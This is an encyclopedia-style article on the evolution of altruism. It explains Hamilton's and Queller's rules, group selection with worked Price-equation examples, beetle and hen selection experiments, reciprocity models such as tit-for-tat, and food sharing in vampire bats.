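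The two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. Van Veelen also did not expect the rule to fail when the amount of help varies continuously, its effects change smoothly and individuals differ little. He expected failures where there are distinct types, as when an animal either eats a member of its brood or does not. How often the rule fails under the counterfactual definition therefore depends partly on how often social behaviour evolves through small changes, which is an empirical question.

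### A family of rules

In a 2025 *eLife* paper, van Veelen proposes to resolve the dispute with what he calls the Generalized Price equation. The usual derivation of Hamilton's rule from the Price equation describes fitness with one term for the individual's own type and one for its partner's. Van Veelen allows many other equations for fitness, as long as each includes a constant and a term for the individual's own genetic value, *g*.

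Each of these equations yields a correct rule because least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every variable in the equation. Since *g* is always one of those variables, the fitted values have the same covariance with *g* as the actual numbers of offspring do. This covariance gives the change due to selection in the Price equation, so replacing the actual numbers with the fitted values does not alter the result.

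For an all-or-nothing behaviour between pairs, there are three such rules. The table applies them to the first example.

| What the fitness equation includes | Altruism spreads when | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Own type | 0 > *c* | *c* = 0.25 − 0.75*p* |
| Own type and partner's type | *rb* > *c* | *r* = 0.25, *b* = 2.2 + 0.6*p*, *c* = 0.8 − 0.6*p* |
| Own type, partner's type and an extra effect when both help | *rb* + *r*′*d* > *c* | *r* = 0.25, *b* = 2, *d* = 1, *c* = 1, *r*′ = 0.25 + 0.75*p* |

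The rule in the bottom row is Queller's rule, which the American biologist David Queller published in 1985. It has a second measure of relatedness, *r*′, which here equals the probability that an altruist's partner is also an altruist. More generally, *r*′ is Cov(*g*, *gg*′)/Var(*g*).

All three rules correctly predict that altruism declines when its frequency is below one third and spreads when it is above. Van Veelen therefore argues that being correct for every population cannot be a reason to prefer Hamilton's rule, because the other two rules are too.

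Nobody uses the rule in the top row for social behaviour, because it is misleading. At a frequency of 50% it gives a cost of −0.125, which implies that helping benefits the helper, but altruists do better because they receive more help. Van Veelen applies the same reasoning to Hamilton's rule. In the example, help has a larger effect on an altruist, but *rb* > *c* gives help the same effect whoever receives it. Only Queller's rule keeps the effects of the behaviour constant and puts everything that depends on the population into relatedness.

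He does not recommend Queller's rule for every case. If the extra effect is zero, Queller's rule reduces to Hamilton's, which is then the simplest informative rule. If groups have more than two members, or individuals help to different degrees, the right equation for fitness may need many more terms. Unlike theorists, who write their own models, field biologists have to infer from data which terms to include, and a small sample may not be enough to distinguish between several possible equations.

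Van Veelen makes a good case that a rule can always be correct and still be uninformative. The values in the middle row reproduce the threshold of one third, but only Queller's rule shows that altruism fails below it because altruists meet too rarely. But Van Veelen's argument does not make Hamilton's rule false or show how often the simpler rule would mislead biologists about real animals.

### Reviews and replies

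*eLife* published the reviewers' comments and van Veelen's answers alongside the paper, and rated the final version "landmark" and "compelling". One reviewer thought the paper might be a big step towards reconciliation, since one of the harshest critics of inclusive fitness was now proposing a version of it. But the reviewer doubted that the approach would be practical, because biologists rarely estimate all the quantities in the ordinary rule and the new rules can require many more. The reviewer also wondered why a similar dispute had not broken out over genes within one body, whose effects often do not simply add together either.

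Another reviewer largely agreed with the mathematics but objected that Price's original covariance equation was already general, so the first step of the argument did not generalise it. Van Veelen conceded this but kept the name, both because he had no better one and because the later steps do extend the regression version and Hamilton's rule.

The same reviewer's deeper objection was that many users of the Price equation say they are only describing a population, not inferring what determines fitness, and that real populations may have no "true" equation to discover. Van Veelen replied that his criticism also applies to purely theoretical work, where the theorist has chosen the fitness equation and has no need to replace it with one that leaves out a term. This reply is strong for theoretical models, but the reviewer's caution still matters for real populations, where even an equation that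 fits well may omit effects too small to detect.

Another reviewer rejected the paper, arguing that Hamilton's rule was already general and exact, that van Veelen had mistaken it for a linear approximation, and that the paper would not change minds. Van Veelen replied that he had repeatedly called the ordinary rule general, and that he had extended the range of fitness equations behind it, not the range of populations it covers. The reviewer who had objected to the terminology agreed with him on this. The reviewer who rejected the paper did not comment on the revision.

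In a University of Amsterdam press release, *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen said that his result "doesn't just close the debate" but also gives biologists a more powerful framework. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), Allen welcomed a theory of non-additive cooperation that was "taking shape". Allen co-wrote the 2013 critique, so his approval does not show that the rule's defenders were persuaded. The hostile review suggests that at least some were not.

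### Whether field studies test the rule

Van Veelen's most practical criticism concerns field studies that estimate *r*, *b* and *c* and report whether the rule holds. Under the regression definition, the rule always holds, so no observation could count against it. Under the counterfactual definition, it can fail, but only if the effects of helping are not additive, and most of these studies assume additivity. He concludes that none of the 12 studies in Bourke's review tested either version, and he blames theorists for giving field biologists a badly posed question.

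Four of the 12 studies nevertheless reported apparent violations, which van Veelen considers spurious. One possible cause is how researchers measure relatedness. The regression version is certain to hold only if *r* comes from the same data on helping as *b* and *c*, but researchers often estimate *r* from family trees or genetic markers across the genome. In a small sample, the two values of *r* can differ enough to reverse the result.

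The criticism is correct if the aim is to test a mathematical rule. But many of these studies also address the narrower question of whether the benefit to relatives is large enough to make up for what the helper loses. For the sweat bee workers, it was not. Such a result suggests that kin selection does not explain the behaviour under present conditions, or that the researchers' estimates are wrong, but it does not refute Hamilton's rule.

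Non-additive effects are also less likely in some kinds of helping than others. Van Veelen points out that when helpers assist a breeding pair, the breeders are not choosing whether to help in return, so the effect of the help cannot depend on whether the recipient also helps. This supports the simple calculation for the long-tailed tits, although two helpers at the same nest could still achieve more or less than twice as much as one.

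Van Veelen thinks the closest thing to a proper test is a 2010 experiment by Jeff Smith, David Van Dyken and Peter Zee on the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. They mixed cooperating and cheating cells in different proportions, measured how well each type formed spores, and fitted equations that allowed for non-additive effects. But the experimenters chose the mixtures, so they did not measure how the two types assort in nature. Much of the curvature in their results came from counting descendants instead of comparing growth rates.

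Comparisons between species avoid part of the problem because they do not require estimates of *b* or *c*. Van Veelen accepts that his argument may have little effect on such comparisons, though he finds them unambitious. These comparisons cannot show whether the effects of helping are additive, but they do test the central idea of kin selection.

### Why assortment still matters

The dispute is mostly about how to describe the effects of kinship on selection. Birch notes that both sides accept that kin selection occurs, though they disagree about its importance in particular cases, such as the origin of sterile workers. One of van Veelen's reviewers observed that biologists generally agree relatedness can allow altruism to evolve where it otherwise could not.

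The first example shows why altruists still need to meet one another when effects are non-additive. If partners meet at random, an altruist has an average advantage of *p* − 1 offspring, which is negative until everyone is an altruist. But altruism spreads even when very rare if relatedness is above one third.

If the extra gain *d* were 2 instead of 1, helping would spread among random partners once more than half the population helped. But each helper would then gain more on average from its own help than it lost, so the behaviour would be mutual benefit rather than altruism. When helpers lose more on average from their own help than they gain, helping still declines among random partners, however much good it does when two altruists meet.

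## Selection between groups

Altruists can also meet one another more often than by chance if some groups contain many more altruists than others. Altruists then do worse than non-altruists within every group, but the groups with the most altruists may produce the most offspring. Biologists call this group selection. They have disagreed about how much it matters since the 1960s, and they later began to disagree about whether it differs from kin selection.

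### Restraint for the good of the group

In 1962 the British zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals breed less when they are in danger of exhausting their food. He thought gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let animals gauge their numbers and adjust their breeding. He recognised that an individual that holds back from breeding leaves fewer offspring. He proposed that restraint evolved because groups without it ate all their food and died out, and restrained groups then spread into the empty land.

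Appeals to the good of the group were common before the mid-1960s, as *Ronald Fisher and group selection* recounts. Wynne-Edwards went further than most by proposing how a benefit to the group could make a behaviour spread, which gave his critics a specific mechanism to attack. John Maynard Smith in 1964 and the American biologist George Williams in 1966 objected that selection within each group favours unrestrained individuals. A bird that lays as many eggs as possible benefits from the food its restrained neighbours have spared, so its descendants take over unless the group dies out first. Groups usually die out much more slowly than individuals do, and a single unrestrained migrant can start the takeover of a restrained group.

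Maynard Smith imagined mice living in haystacks, each colonised by one fertilised female. Her descendants breed there for several generations, then all the mice leave and mix. He assumed that selfish mice would completely replace altruists in any haystack that contained both. Altruism could therefore survive only in haystacks whose founders carried no selfish allele, and he doubted that such conditions were common. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson later objected that he had assumed the worst possible outcome for altruists within groups instead of deriving it.

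In less extreme models, altruists also survive only under narrow conditions. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a simulation in which altruism costs 3% of fitness and groups of pure altruists have twice the fitness of purely selfish ones. With 25 members in each group and migrants replacing a fifth of those that die, both types persist. Doubling either the group size or the cost eliminates the altruists.

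Williams accepted that group selection was possible, but he wanted biologists to invoke it only when selection between individuals could not explain the facts. A herd of deer may escape predators because each deer is fast, without any adaptation of the herd as a whole. Selection between individuals could also explain small clutches of eggs, so they do not demonstrate restraint. The British ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds lay about as many eggs as they can raise, since a larger brood may leave fewer survivors.

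### How altruists can lose in every group and still increase

Suppose two groups each have 100 individuals, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Everyone would leave 10 offspring without altruism. Each altruist gives up one offspring (*c* = 1) and adds five to its group's total (*b* = 5), spread evenly over all members. Every member therefore gains five times the proportion of altruists in its group, or four offspring in the first group and one in the second.

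| | Group with 80 altruists | Group with 20 altruists | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 10 − 1 + 4 = 13 | 10 − 1 + 1 = 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11.6 |
| Total offspring | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
| Altruists' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists' share after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The share of altruists falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because the group with 80 altruists now produces 55% of the offspring. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

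Altruists average more offspring than non-altruists in the right-hand column, but any altruist in either group would have left more offspring if it had not helped. Sober and Wilson, who defended group selection in their 1998 book *Unto Others*, use the term "averaging fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from such averages that altruism benefits the altruist.

The overall gain is also temporary unless something keeps the groups different. If the groups grow separately at these rates and never mix, altruists peak at 59% of the population in the eighth generation and then decline towards zero, because non-altruists are still gaining inside the group that has come to dominate. If all the young mix and form new groups of 100 at random, the groups have nearly the same share of altruists, and altruism declines at once. Altruism can keep spreading only if new groups bring altruists together, for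 instance when a few relatives found each one.

### The two-level Price equation

Hamilton's rule makes the same prediction. An altruist's group contains on average 68% altruists, because 80% of altruists live in the group that is 80% altruists, and the rest live in the group that is 20% altruists. A non-altruist's group contains on average 32%. The difference is relatedness, *r* = 0.36, so *rb* is 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1. This measure of relatedness counts the altruist among the members it helps, but the altruist gets back only 0.05 of an offspring from its own act.

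In 1972 George Price extended his equation to populations divided into groups. For groups of equal size and fair inheritance, it is

*w̄*Δ*p* = Cov(*W*, *G*) + E(Covₖ(*w*, *g*))

Here *W* is the average number of offspring per member of a group, and *G* is the group's share of altruists. Their covariance measures selection between groups. Covₖ(*w*, *g*) is the covariance between individuals' number of offspring and their genetic values in group *k*. E denotes the average of this covariance over groups, which measures selection within groups.

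The result comes from using the ordinary Price equation twice. The first use treats each group as a unit and gives Cov(*W*, *G*) + E(*W*Δ*G*), where Δ*G* is the change in the share of altruists from a group's members to their offspring. The second applies the equation within one group and shows that *W*Δ*G* equals Covₖ(*w*, *g*).

In the example, selection between groups contributes 0.36 and selection within groups contributes −0.16. Dividing the total of 0.20 by the average fitness of 12 gives a rise of 0.017, from 50% to 51.7%.

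The connection with Hamilton's rule is exact here. Each altruist adds *b* − *c* offspring to its group, so the between-group term is (*b* − *c*)Var(*G*). The within-group term is −*c* times the average variance inside groups. Relatedness is the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups, or 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The two terms therefore add up to

Var(*g*)[*r*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *r*)*c*] = Var(*g*)(*rb* − *c*).

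### Whether kin selection and group selection are the same process

Because of this algebra, many biologists hold that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing the same process. When relatedness is higher, groups differ more from each other and members within a group differ less, which strengthens selection between groups and weakens selection within them.

Hamilton took much the same view in 1975, as Frank recounts. Haldane had suggested that tribes with the most altruists might split into new tribes most often. Hamilton observed that this could be described either as increasing the differences between groups or as making recipients more likely to carry the altruist's allele. He thought inclusive fitness was the more general approach because it also covers populations without clear groups, such as animals that settle near their birthplace. But he was willing to talk about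 group selection where groups were obvious. Frank adds that biologists using different approaches usually make roughly the same predictions about the same problem.

Some small wasps produce a surplus of daughters, which can be explained by either group selection or kin selection. The young mate where they hatch, and the females then leave to lay eggs elsewhere. A few sons can fertilise all the daughters, so in the group selection explanation, a group of broods with a surplus of daughters sends out more mated females. In the kin selection explanation, which Frank used in his work on fig wasps, an extra son is worth less to his mother when he competes for mates with her other relatives.

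Sober and Wilson accept the mathematical equivalence but think it leaves out causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* similarly distinguishes what interacts with the environment during selection from what results. An allele's average success records the result but does not show whether groups with more altruists did better because their members helped one another, or whether each member would have done just as well alone.

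The two-level Price equation does not always answer the causal question either, as the British philosopher Samir Okasha explained in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Suppose an allele gives its carrier two extra offspring and affects nobody else, and that there are 80 carriers in one group of 100 and 20 in another. The equation divides the total effect of 0.5 into 0.18 from selection between groups and 0.32 from selection within them, even though a carrier would gain the same two offspring in any group.

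Contextual analysis avoids this mistake by using regression to separate the effect of an individual's own type from that of its group's composition. The estimated group effect is zero for this allele and 5 in the altruism example. But the method can also mislead when every group must contribute the same number of offspring, because it may then show group selection even though no group outproduces another.

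Some of the disagreement is about words. Tooby (2023), in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, would like to ban the term "group selection" because it covers several distinct theories. In the example above, a group succeeds by producing more individuals, and the equivalence with kin selection is clear. Wynne-Edwards was thinking of groups that die out or start new groups. Counting daughter groups is a different measure of success, and the algebra above does not show that selection under this measure reduces to Hamilton's rule.

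The causal question is still worth asking when the predictions agree. A biologist who knows that *rb* exceeds *c* can infer that altruism should spread, but not whether the altruists' groups compete with one another or how a change in migration would affect them.

### Selecting beetle populations by size

Laboratory experiments can impose stronger selection between groups than critics expect in nature. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) selected populations of flour beetles by their number of adults. He started each population with 16 beetles and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next set, and in another he used the smallest. Each control population founded one successor, so selection could act only within populations.

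*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the lines Wade selected for large populations averaged 178 adults and those he selected for small populations averaged 20. The controls fell from over 200 adults to about 50. Selection within populations was therefore reducing their size, and selection between populations could largely offset this.

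The small populations are relevant to Wynne-Edwards's idea because animals can keep their numbers low by breeding less. Yudkowsky reports in his essay that the adults instead evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", and argues that the group selectionists should have expected this.

Wade's own results were more varied. On average, beetles from the small populations equalled or exceeded the controls in every trait he tested, so they showed no sign of general restraint. But the small populations differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits. Some had higher rates of cannibalism than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, and the lower egg-laying resembled restraint. Wade's abstract mentions changes in cannibalism but not the sex of the victims, so the detail about female larvae needs other support.

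Wade selected for groups with few adults, and any inherited trait that reduced the number of adults could spread. Although the experiment does not show that selection for small groups must produce cannibals, it shows that knowing what would benefit a group, or what target an experimenter has set for it, is not enough to predict which behaviour will evolve.

Later experiments often found a response too. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that group selection occurred in all the studies it reviewed and was often as strong as individual selection. But *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* found no change in population size after six rounds of selection for larger or smaller populations. Differences in population size were only weakly inherited, if at all, so selecting between populations could do little to change the size of later ones.

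### Selecting hens by the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group.

| Result in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
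| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Output per hen housed rose by 160%, mainly because the hens lived about twice as long. By generation 6, their death rate was similar to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone and had no cagemates to attack them.

In ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, D. S. Wilson says that Muir bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage, and that these hens were violent and egg production fell. The abstract of Muir's paper does not mention this line; it compares the selected hens with unselected ones. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the selected hens' behaviour with that of unselected and commercial stocks. Wilson's account is therefore weaker evidence than the survival figures.

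*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* compared the two approaches in Japanese quail. Selecting for the inherited effect on a bird's own weight did not increase weight over 23 cycles, and it increased deaths. Selection that also counted each bird's inherited effect on its companions increased weight. This supports Wilson's main point that an animal can look productive because it suppresses its neighbours.

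Wilson rejects the claim that Muir's experiment was really kin selection. He argues that kinship can't explain why two breeding methods give different results if both use siblings. He is right, but kinship still contributes to the result. Housing families together makes the cages differ more from one another, so choosing between cages has a greater effect. Taking one hen from each cage would remove that advantage, because every cage would contribute equally and a hen would compete only with her relatives. Local competition similarly cancels the benefit of helping kin in Taylor's model.

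These experiments show that groups can differ in heritable ways and that selection can act on those differences. They do not show how often this happens in nature, where no breeder selects among whole groups. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* says that selection between groups works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange migrants and die out completely. Most biologists think these conditions occur together too rarely for selection between groups to be a likely general explanation of cooperation.

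### Cultural group selection in humans

Darwin suggested in 1871 that a tribe whose members were ready to help one another and to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. He also saw that the man most willing to die for his companions would often leave no children. Marriage and migration between tribes add to the difficulty by reducing the genetic differences that selection between groups depends on.

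Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that groups can keep different learned customs even when migration mixes their genes. People tend to copy the majority and successful individuals, and they may punish anyone who breaks a local norm. An immigrant brings her genes but may adopt her new neighbours' customs. A norm that strengthens the group can then spread when the group conquers others, attracts migrants or is imitated. In this process, called cultural group selection, a norm succeeds when more people hold it, even if those people do not have more children.

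Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries in 2009, using survey answers to measure cultural differences. About 8% of the cultural variation lay between neighbours, compared with about 0.5% of the genetic variation. If these fractions were used as *r* in the group example, the benefit of altruism would have to exceed 12.5 times its cost under cultural selection and 200 times its cost under genetic selection. The comparison supports the claim that group selection can act more strongly on cultural variation than on genetic variation. But survey answers are only a rough guide to norms of cooperation, and modern countries differ greatly from the small groups of the past.

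Cultural group selection may still be slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea to estimate that a norm beneficial to groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. A group could go extinct without all its members dying, because survivors often scattered and joined other groups. The estimate makes cultural group selection a plausible explanation for slow changes in social organisation but a poor one for customs that spread within a few generations.

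In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argues that the comparison with natural selection adds little, because people often invent customs deliberately, whereas mutations arise without regard to their usefulness. Societies also succeed by gaining wealth, territory or influence, and need not produce copies of themselves. And many people who fight for their group do so because leaders force or deceive them, so their fighting is poor evidence of an evolved readiness for self-sacrifice.

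Selection can favour one custom over another however each began, so the objection about invention is not decisive. A more serious problem is that societies have no clear equivalent of offspring, which makes it hard to say how much a norm spread because the groups holding it did better than others. Differences in cooperation between societies do not settle this either, because they may have causes other than culture. In 2011 Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found large differences in cooperation between villages of a single ethnic group in India, and linked them more to local population and environment than to culture.

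Cultural group selection also does not necessarily produce altruism. If villagers punish anyone who refuses to share food, a villager may lose more by refusing than by sharing, so selfish individuals no longer have an advantage within the village. Competition between villages can then spread the norm of sharing without selection within villages opposing it. But when sharing saves a villager from a larger loss, it is mutual benefit rather than altruism, and the theory must still explain why anyone punishes others at a loss to themselves.

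## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment among non-relatives

Helping can also spread among unrelated individuals through reciprocity, in which helpers eventually get help in return. Reciprocity is direct when the recipient returns the help, and indirect when others help the helper because they know what it did. In both forms, an individual that accepts help and gives none seems to do best, so biologists have to explain what stops such cheats from taking over.

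### Trivers's argument

Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, imagined a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying unless a stranger jumps in. The rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning, in which case both men die. If they never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from the risk. But if the man he saved rescues him later at the same odds, each has exchanged a one-in-two chance of death for a chance of about one in ten.

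A man who accepts rescue but never attempts one does better than a man who does both, unless his refusal loses him future help. Trivers argued that selection can act against cheats if others stop helping them and the lost help is worth more than the effort they saved. He applied the idea to cleaner fish, birds' warning calls and people. He also proposed that friendship, gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved because they regulate such exchanges.

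### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Biologists usually analyse reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to help the other without knowing what the other will do. With the usual values, helping costs the helper 1 offspring and gives the recipient 3, so each player gains or loses the following number of offspring in one round.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
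|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing to help gains a player one more offspring than helping, whatever the partner does, but two players who both refuse gain none, when they could have gained two each by helping. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this. Neither player has a reason to help in the last round, so neither loses any future help by refusing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

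The result changes if the players never know which round is the last. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another. A player using tit-for-tat helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two such players help each other in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *w*), so each player gains (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average.

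A constant defector, which never helps, gains *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. A rare defector among tit-for-tat players therefore does worse than they do when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* > *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. In the example, the chance of another round must exceed one third.

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Gain of a tit-for-tat player from another | Gain of a defector from a tit-for-tat player |
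|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, *r* > *c*/*b*, with the chance of another round in place of relatedness. But under reciprocity the benefit returns to the helper itself rather than going to other carriers of its allele.

### Axelrod and Hamilton's tournament

In 1981 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton showed that tit-for-tat can resist every other strategy if the chance of another round is high enough. Because a tit-for-tat player responds only to the last move, they needed to check only two rivals, one that always refuses and one that alternates between refusing and helping. In the game above, neither can spread among tit-for-tat players when *w* exceeds *c*/*b*.

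Axelrod had also invited game theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament of 200-round games. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the 14 entries and had the highest average score. He published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod and Hamilton attributed its success to the fact that a tit-for-tat player is never the first to refuse, retaliates when its partner refuses, and resumes helping as soon as its partner does. The scores depended on which other strategies people entered, so the tournaments do not show that tit-for-tat is always best.

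Constant defection is also stable, whatever the chance of another round. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses one offspring to each new partner and gets nothing back. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that reciprocity could begin if the first reciprocators met one another more often than by chance, for example because they were kin. If *w* is 0.5, each gains 4 offspring from another reciprocator and loses 1 to a defector, so they have more offspring than the defectors once more than a fifth of their partners are reciprocators. If *w* is 0.9, about one partner in twenty is enough. Defectors cannot invade an established population of tit-for-tat players, even if they arrive in a cluster.

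### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Even a willing helper may sometimes fail to help, by mistake or because it has nothing to give. If one of two tit-for-tat players fails to help once, its partner refuses in the next round, the first player copies that refusal in the round after, and they keep taking turns refusing until another mistake interrupts them. Over a long game, even rare mistakes leave each player helping only half the time, so their average gain falls from 2 offspring per round to 1.

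A more forgiving player sometimes helps after a refusal. If it forgives one refusal in three, each mistake leads to two retaliations on average. A constant defector then gets 3 offspring in about a third of rounds, or 1 per round on average, still less than the 2 that cooperating players get. In a long game, the player can forgive almost two refusals in three before defectors do better. In simulations that Martin Nowak and the Austrian mathematician Karl Sigmund published in 1992, tit-for-tat first displaced the defectors, and a more generous strategy then displaced tit-for-tat.

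The following year they reported that a different strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, often did better than tit-for-tat. A player repeats its last move if its partner helped and changes it if its partner refused. If two players use this strategy and one refuses by mistake, both refuse in the next round and then go back to helping. But a player using it helps a constant defector every second round, so the defector averages half of *b* per round. The strategy can therefore resist constant defectors only if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

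Win-stay, lose-shift also guards against the gradual spread of unconditional helpers. Among tit-for-tat players that make no mistakes, unconditional helpers do as well as the others, so they can become common by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. A win-stay, lose-shift player that mistakenly refuses to help an unconditional helper gets a higher payoff and keeps refusing, which puts unconditional helpers at a disadvantage.

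### Reputation

Indirect reciprocity can work even if the same two individuals never meet twice. In the simplest model, everybody helps each new partner unless they know that the partner refuses to help others. Let *q* be the chance that they know a refuser's reputation. A helper gives once and receives once, so it gains *b* − *c*. A rare refuser gives nothing and receives help only from those who do not know its reputation, so it gains *b*(1 − *q*). Helpers do better when *q* > *c*/*b*.

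In the example, helpers have more offspring than refusers only if individuals know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a helper averages 2 offspring per opportunity, compared with 1.5 for a refuser.

The model leaves out the possibility that someone who refuses to help a known cheat will look like a cheat to an observer who saw only the refusal. If observers count every refusal as bad, refusing to help a cheat damages the refuser's own reputation. Observers can avoid this by considering who was refused, but they then need to know the recipient's past as well as the actor's.

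### Choosing partners and punishing cheats

An individual can also leave a poor partner for a better one. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity*, distinguish this partner choice from partner control, in which an individual rewards or punishes the same partner over time. Partner choice does not require a brain, since plants and the fungi on their roots both exchange more nutrients with partners that give better returns. But it deters cheats only if losing a partner harms them, which it does not if they can immediately find another victim.

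Punishment goes further than refusing help, because the punisher gives up some of its own reproduction to reduce the cheat's. Suppose that a group member gains 1 offspring by refusing to help, but loses 2 if it is punished, and that punishing it reduces the punisher's offspring by 0.5. A punished refuser then has 1 fewer offspring than if it had helped. The free-rider problem of punishment is that a member that helps but leaves the punishing to others has 0.5 more offspring than a punisher and enjoys the same cooperation. Selection therefore reduces the number of punishers until refusers again have more offspring than helpers.

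The problem is smaller where refusal to cooperate is so rare that punishers seldom have to act, and competition between groups may favour customs of punishing. It disappears if the punisher itself gains enough from the cheat's better behaviour, as can happen in cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish called clients. A male and female may clean the same client, and if the female cheats by biting it, the client leaves and the male loses his meal too. In 2010 Nichola Raihani, Alexandra Grutter and Redouan Bshary reported that males chased females that cheated, and that the females then cheated less. A later study, *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, used 24 established pairs from the Great Barrier Reef to test whether familiarity matters.

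### Whether reciprocity is altruism

Tit-for-tat counts as altruism only if helping lowers the player's lifetime total of offspring, and in this model it cannot resist defectors when that happens. If *w* is 0.5, the player gains 4 offspring from a partner that also plays tit-for-tat, and would have gained 3 by never helping. Its helping is therefore mutual benefit, as West, Griffin and Gardner argued about reciprocity in general in 2007. If *w* is 0.2, helping lowers the player's total from 3 to 2.5 and is altruistic, but defectors take over.

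The same is true of helping for the sake of reputation. But punishment is altruistic, by the definition used here, when the punisher never recovers the fitness it loses and the rest of its group benefits. This raises the original puzzle of altruism again, because free riders share the benefit without losing fitness by punishing.

Some biologists keep Trivers's term, "reciprocal altruism", because the helper gives something up now and may never get help in return, whereas a bird that joins a flock is safer at once. Some definitions of reciprocity therefore require a net loss of fitness at the time of helping. Carter and Wilkinson, who call Trivers's term a misnomer, reply that nobody has demonstrated such a temporary loss. They doubt that anyone could, because an act that raises expected lifetime fitness cannot also lower it. The delay and the risk of being cheated matter, but the word "reciprocity"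 already implies them.

### Food sharing in vampire bats

Common vampire bats feed only on blood, and a bat that finds none one night may get a regurgitated meal from a roost-mate. Blood is worth more to a hungry bat than to one that has just fed, so sharing can easily help the recipient more than it harms the donor. Wilkinson's classic 1984 study, *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, concluded that sharing in the wild depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate.

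Wilkinson's evidence on food sharing between unrelated bats was limited. He saw 110 cases of sharing in Costa Rica, and 70% were mothers feeding their pups. Among the rest, he knew the kinship and roosting history of the bats in 21 cases, only one of which was between non-kin. He also kept nine bats from two wild populations, nearly all unrelated, and deprived one of food each night. Bats from the hungry bat's own population made 12 of the 13 donations. On six occasions, an unrelated bat that the hungry bat had previously fed could have returned the favor, and it did so on four of them, more often than expected by chance.

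Carter and Wilkinson, in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tested the idea on a larger scale by fasting 20 captive bats, one at a time, to induce sharing on 48 days over two years. The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. Unrelated bats made up 64% of the sharing pairs, close to the 67% expected if bats had no preference for kin. Donors started more of the exchanges than recipients did, so hungry bats were probably not harassing others into feeding them.

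Food sharing between vampire bats balanced out over long periods rather than through tit-for-tat. About four partners fed each hungry bat, and the amount a bat gave a partner was only weakly correlated (0.28) with what it had last received from that partner. Researchers estimate the amount of food from how long one bat licks another's mouth. A 2025 review, *Does Mouth-Licking In Vampire Bats Serve Other Functions Besides Food Sharing*, supports this method for long bouts, though short ones can also be begging or an offer of food.

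To see how these relationships start, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, brought together 27 adult females from two distant sites in Panama. Over 15 months and 638 fasting trials, new grooming relationships formed in 78% of the possible pairs of adult females, and new food-sharing relationships in only 16%. A bat groomed a future donor more and more until that donor first fed it, after which the rate stopped rising. Thirteen pairs of former strangers fed each other, compared with 4.6 expected by chance. The bats seemed to test one another with grooming, which risks less than giving food, before they shared food. Strangers began sharing after an average of 18 days in pairs or small groups, but after 232 days in a large group with all their familiar partners, which suggests that bats take account of which other partners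 are available.

Bats may instead prefer partners with a similar smell or temperament. If so, their first meeting should predict their later relationship. Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats*, found that the first six hours together did not clearly predict grooming or food sharing over the next ten months, though they could compare only 26 pairs.

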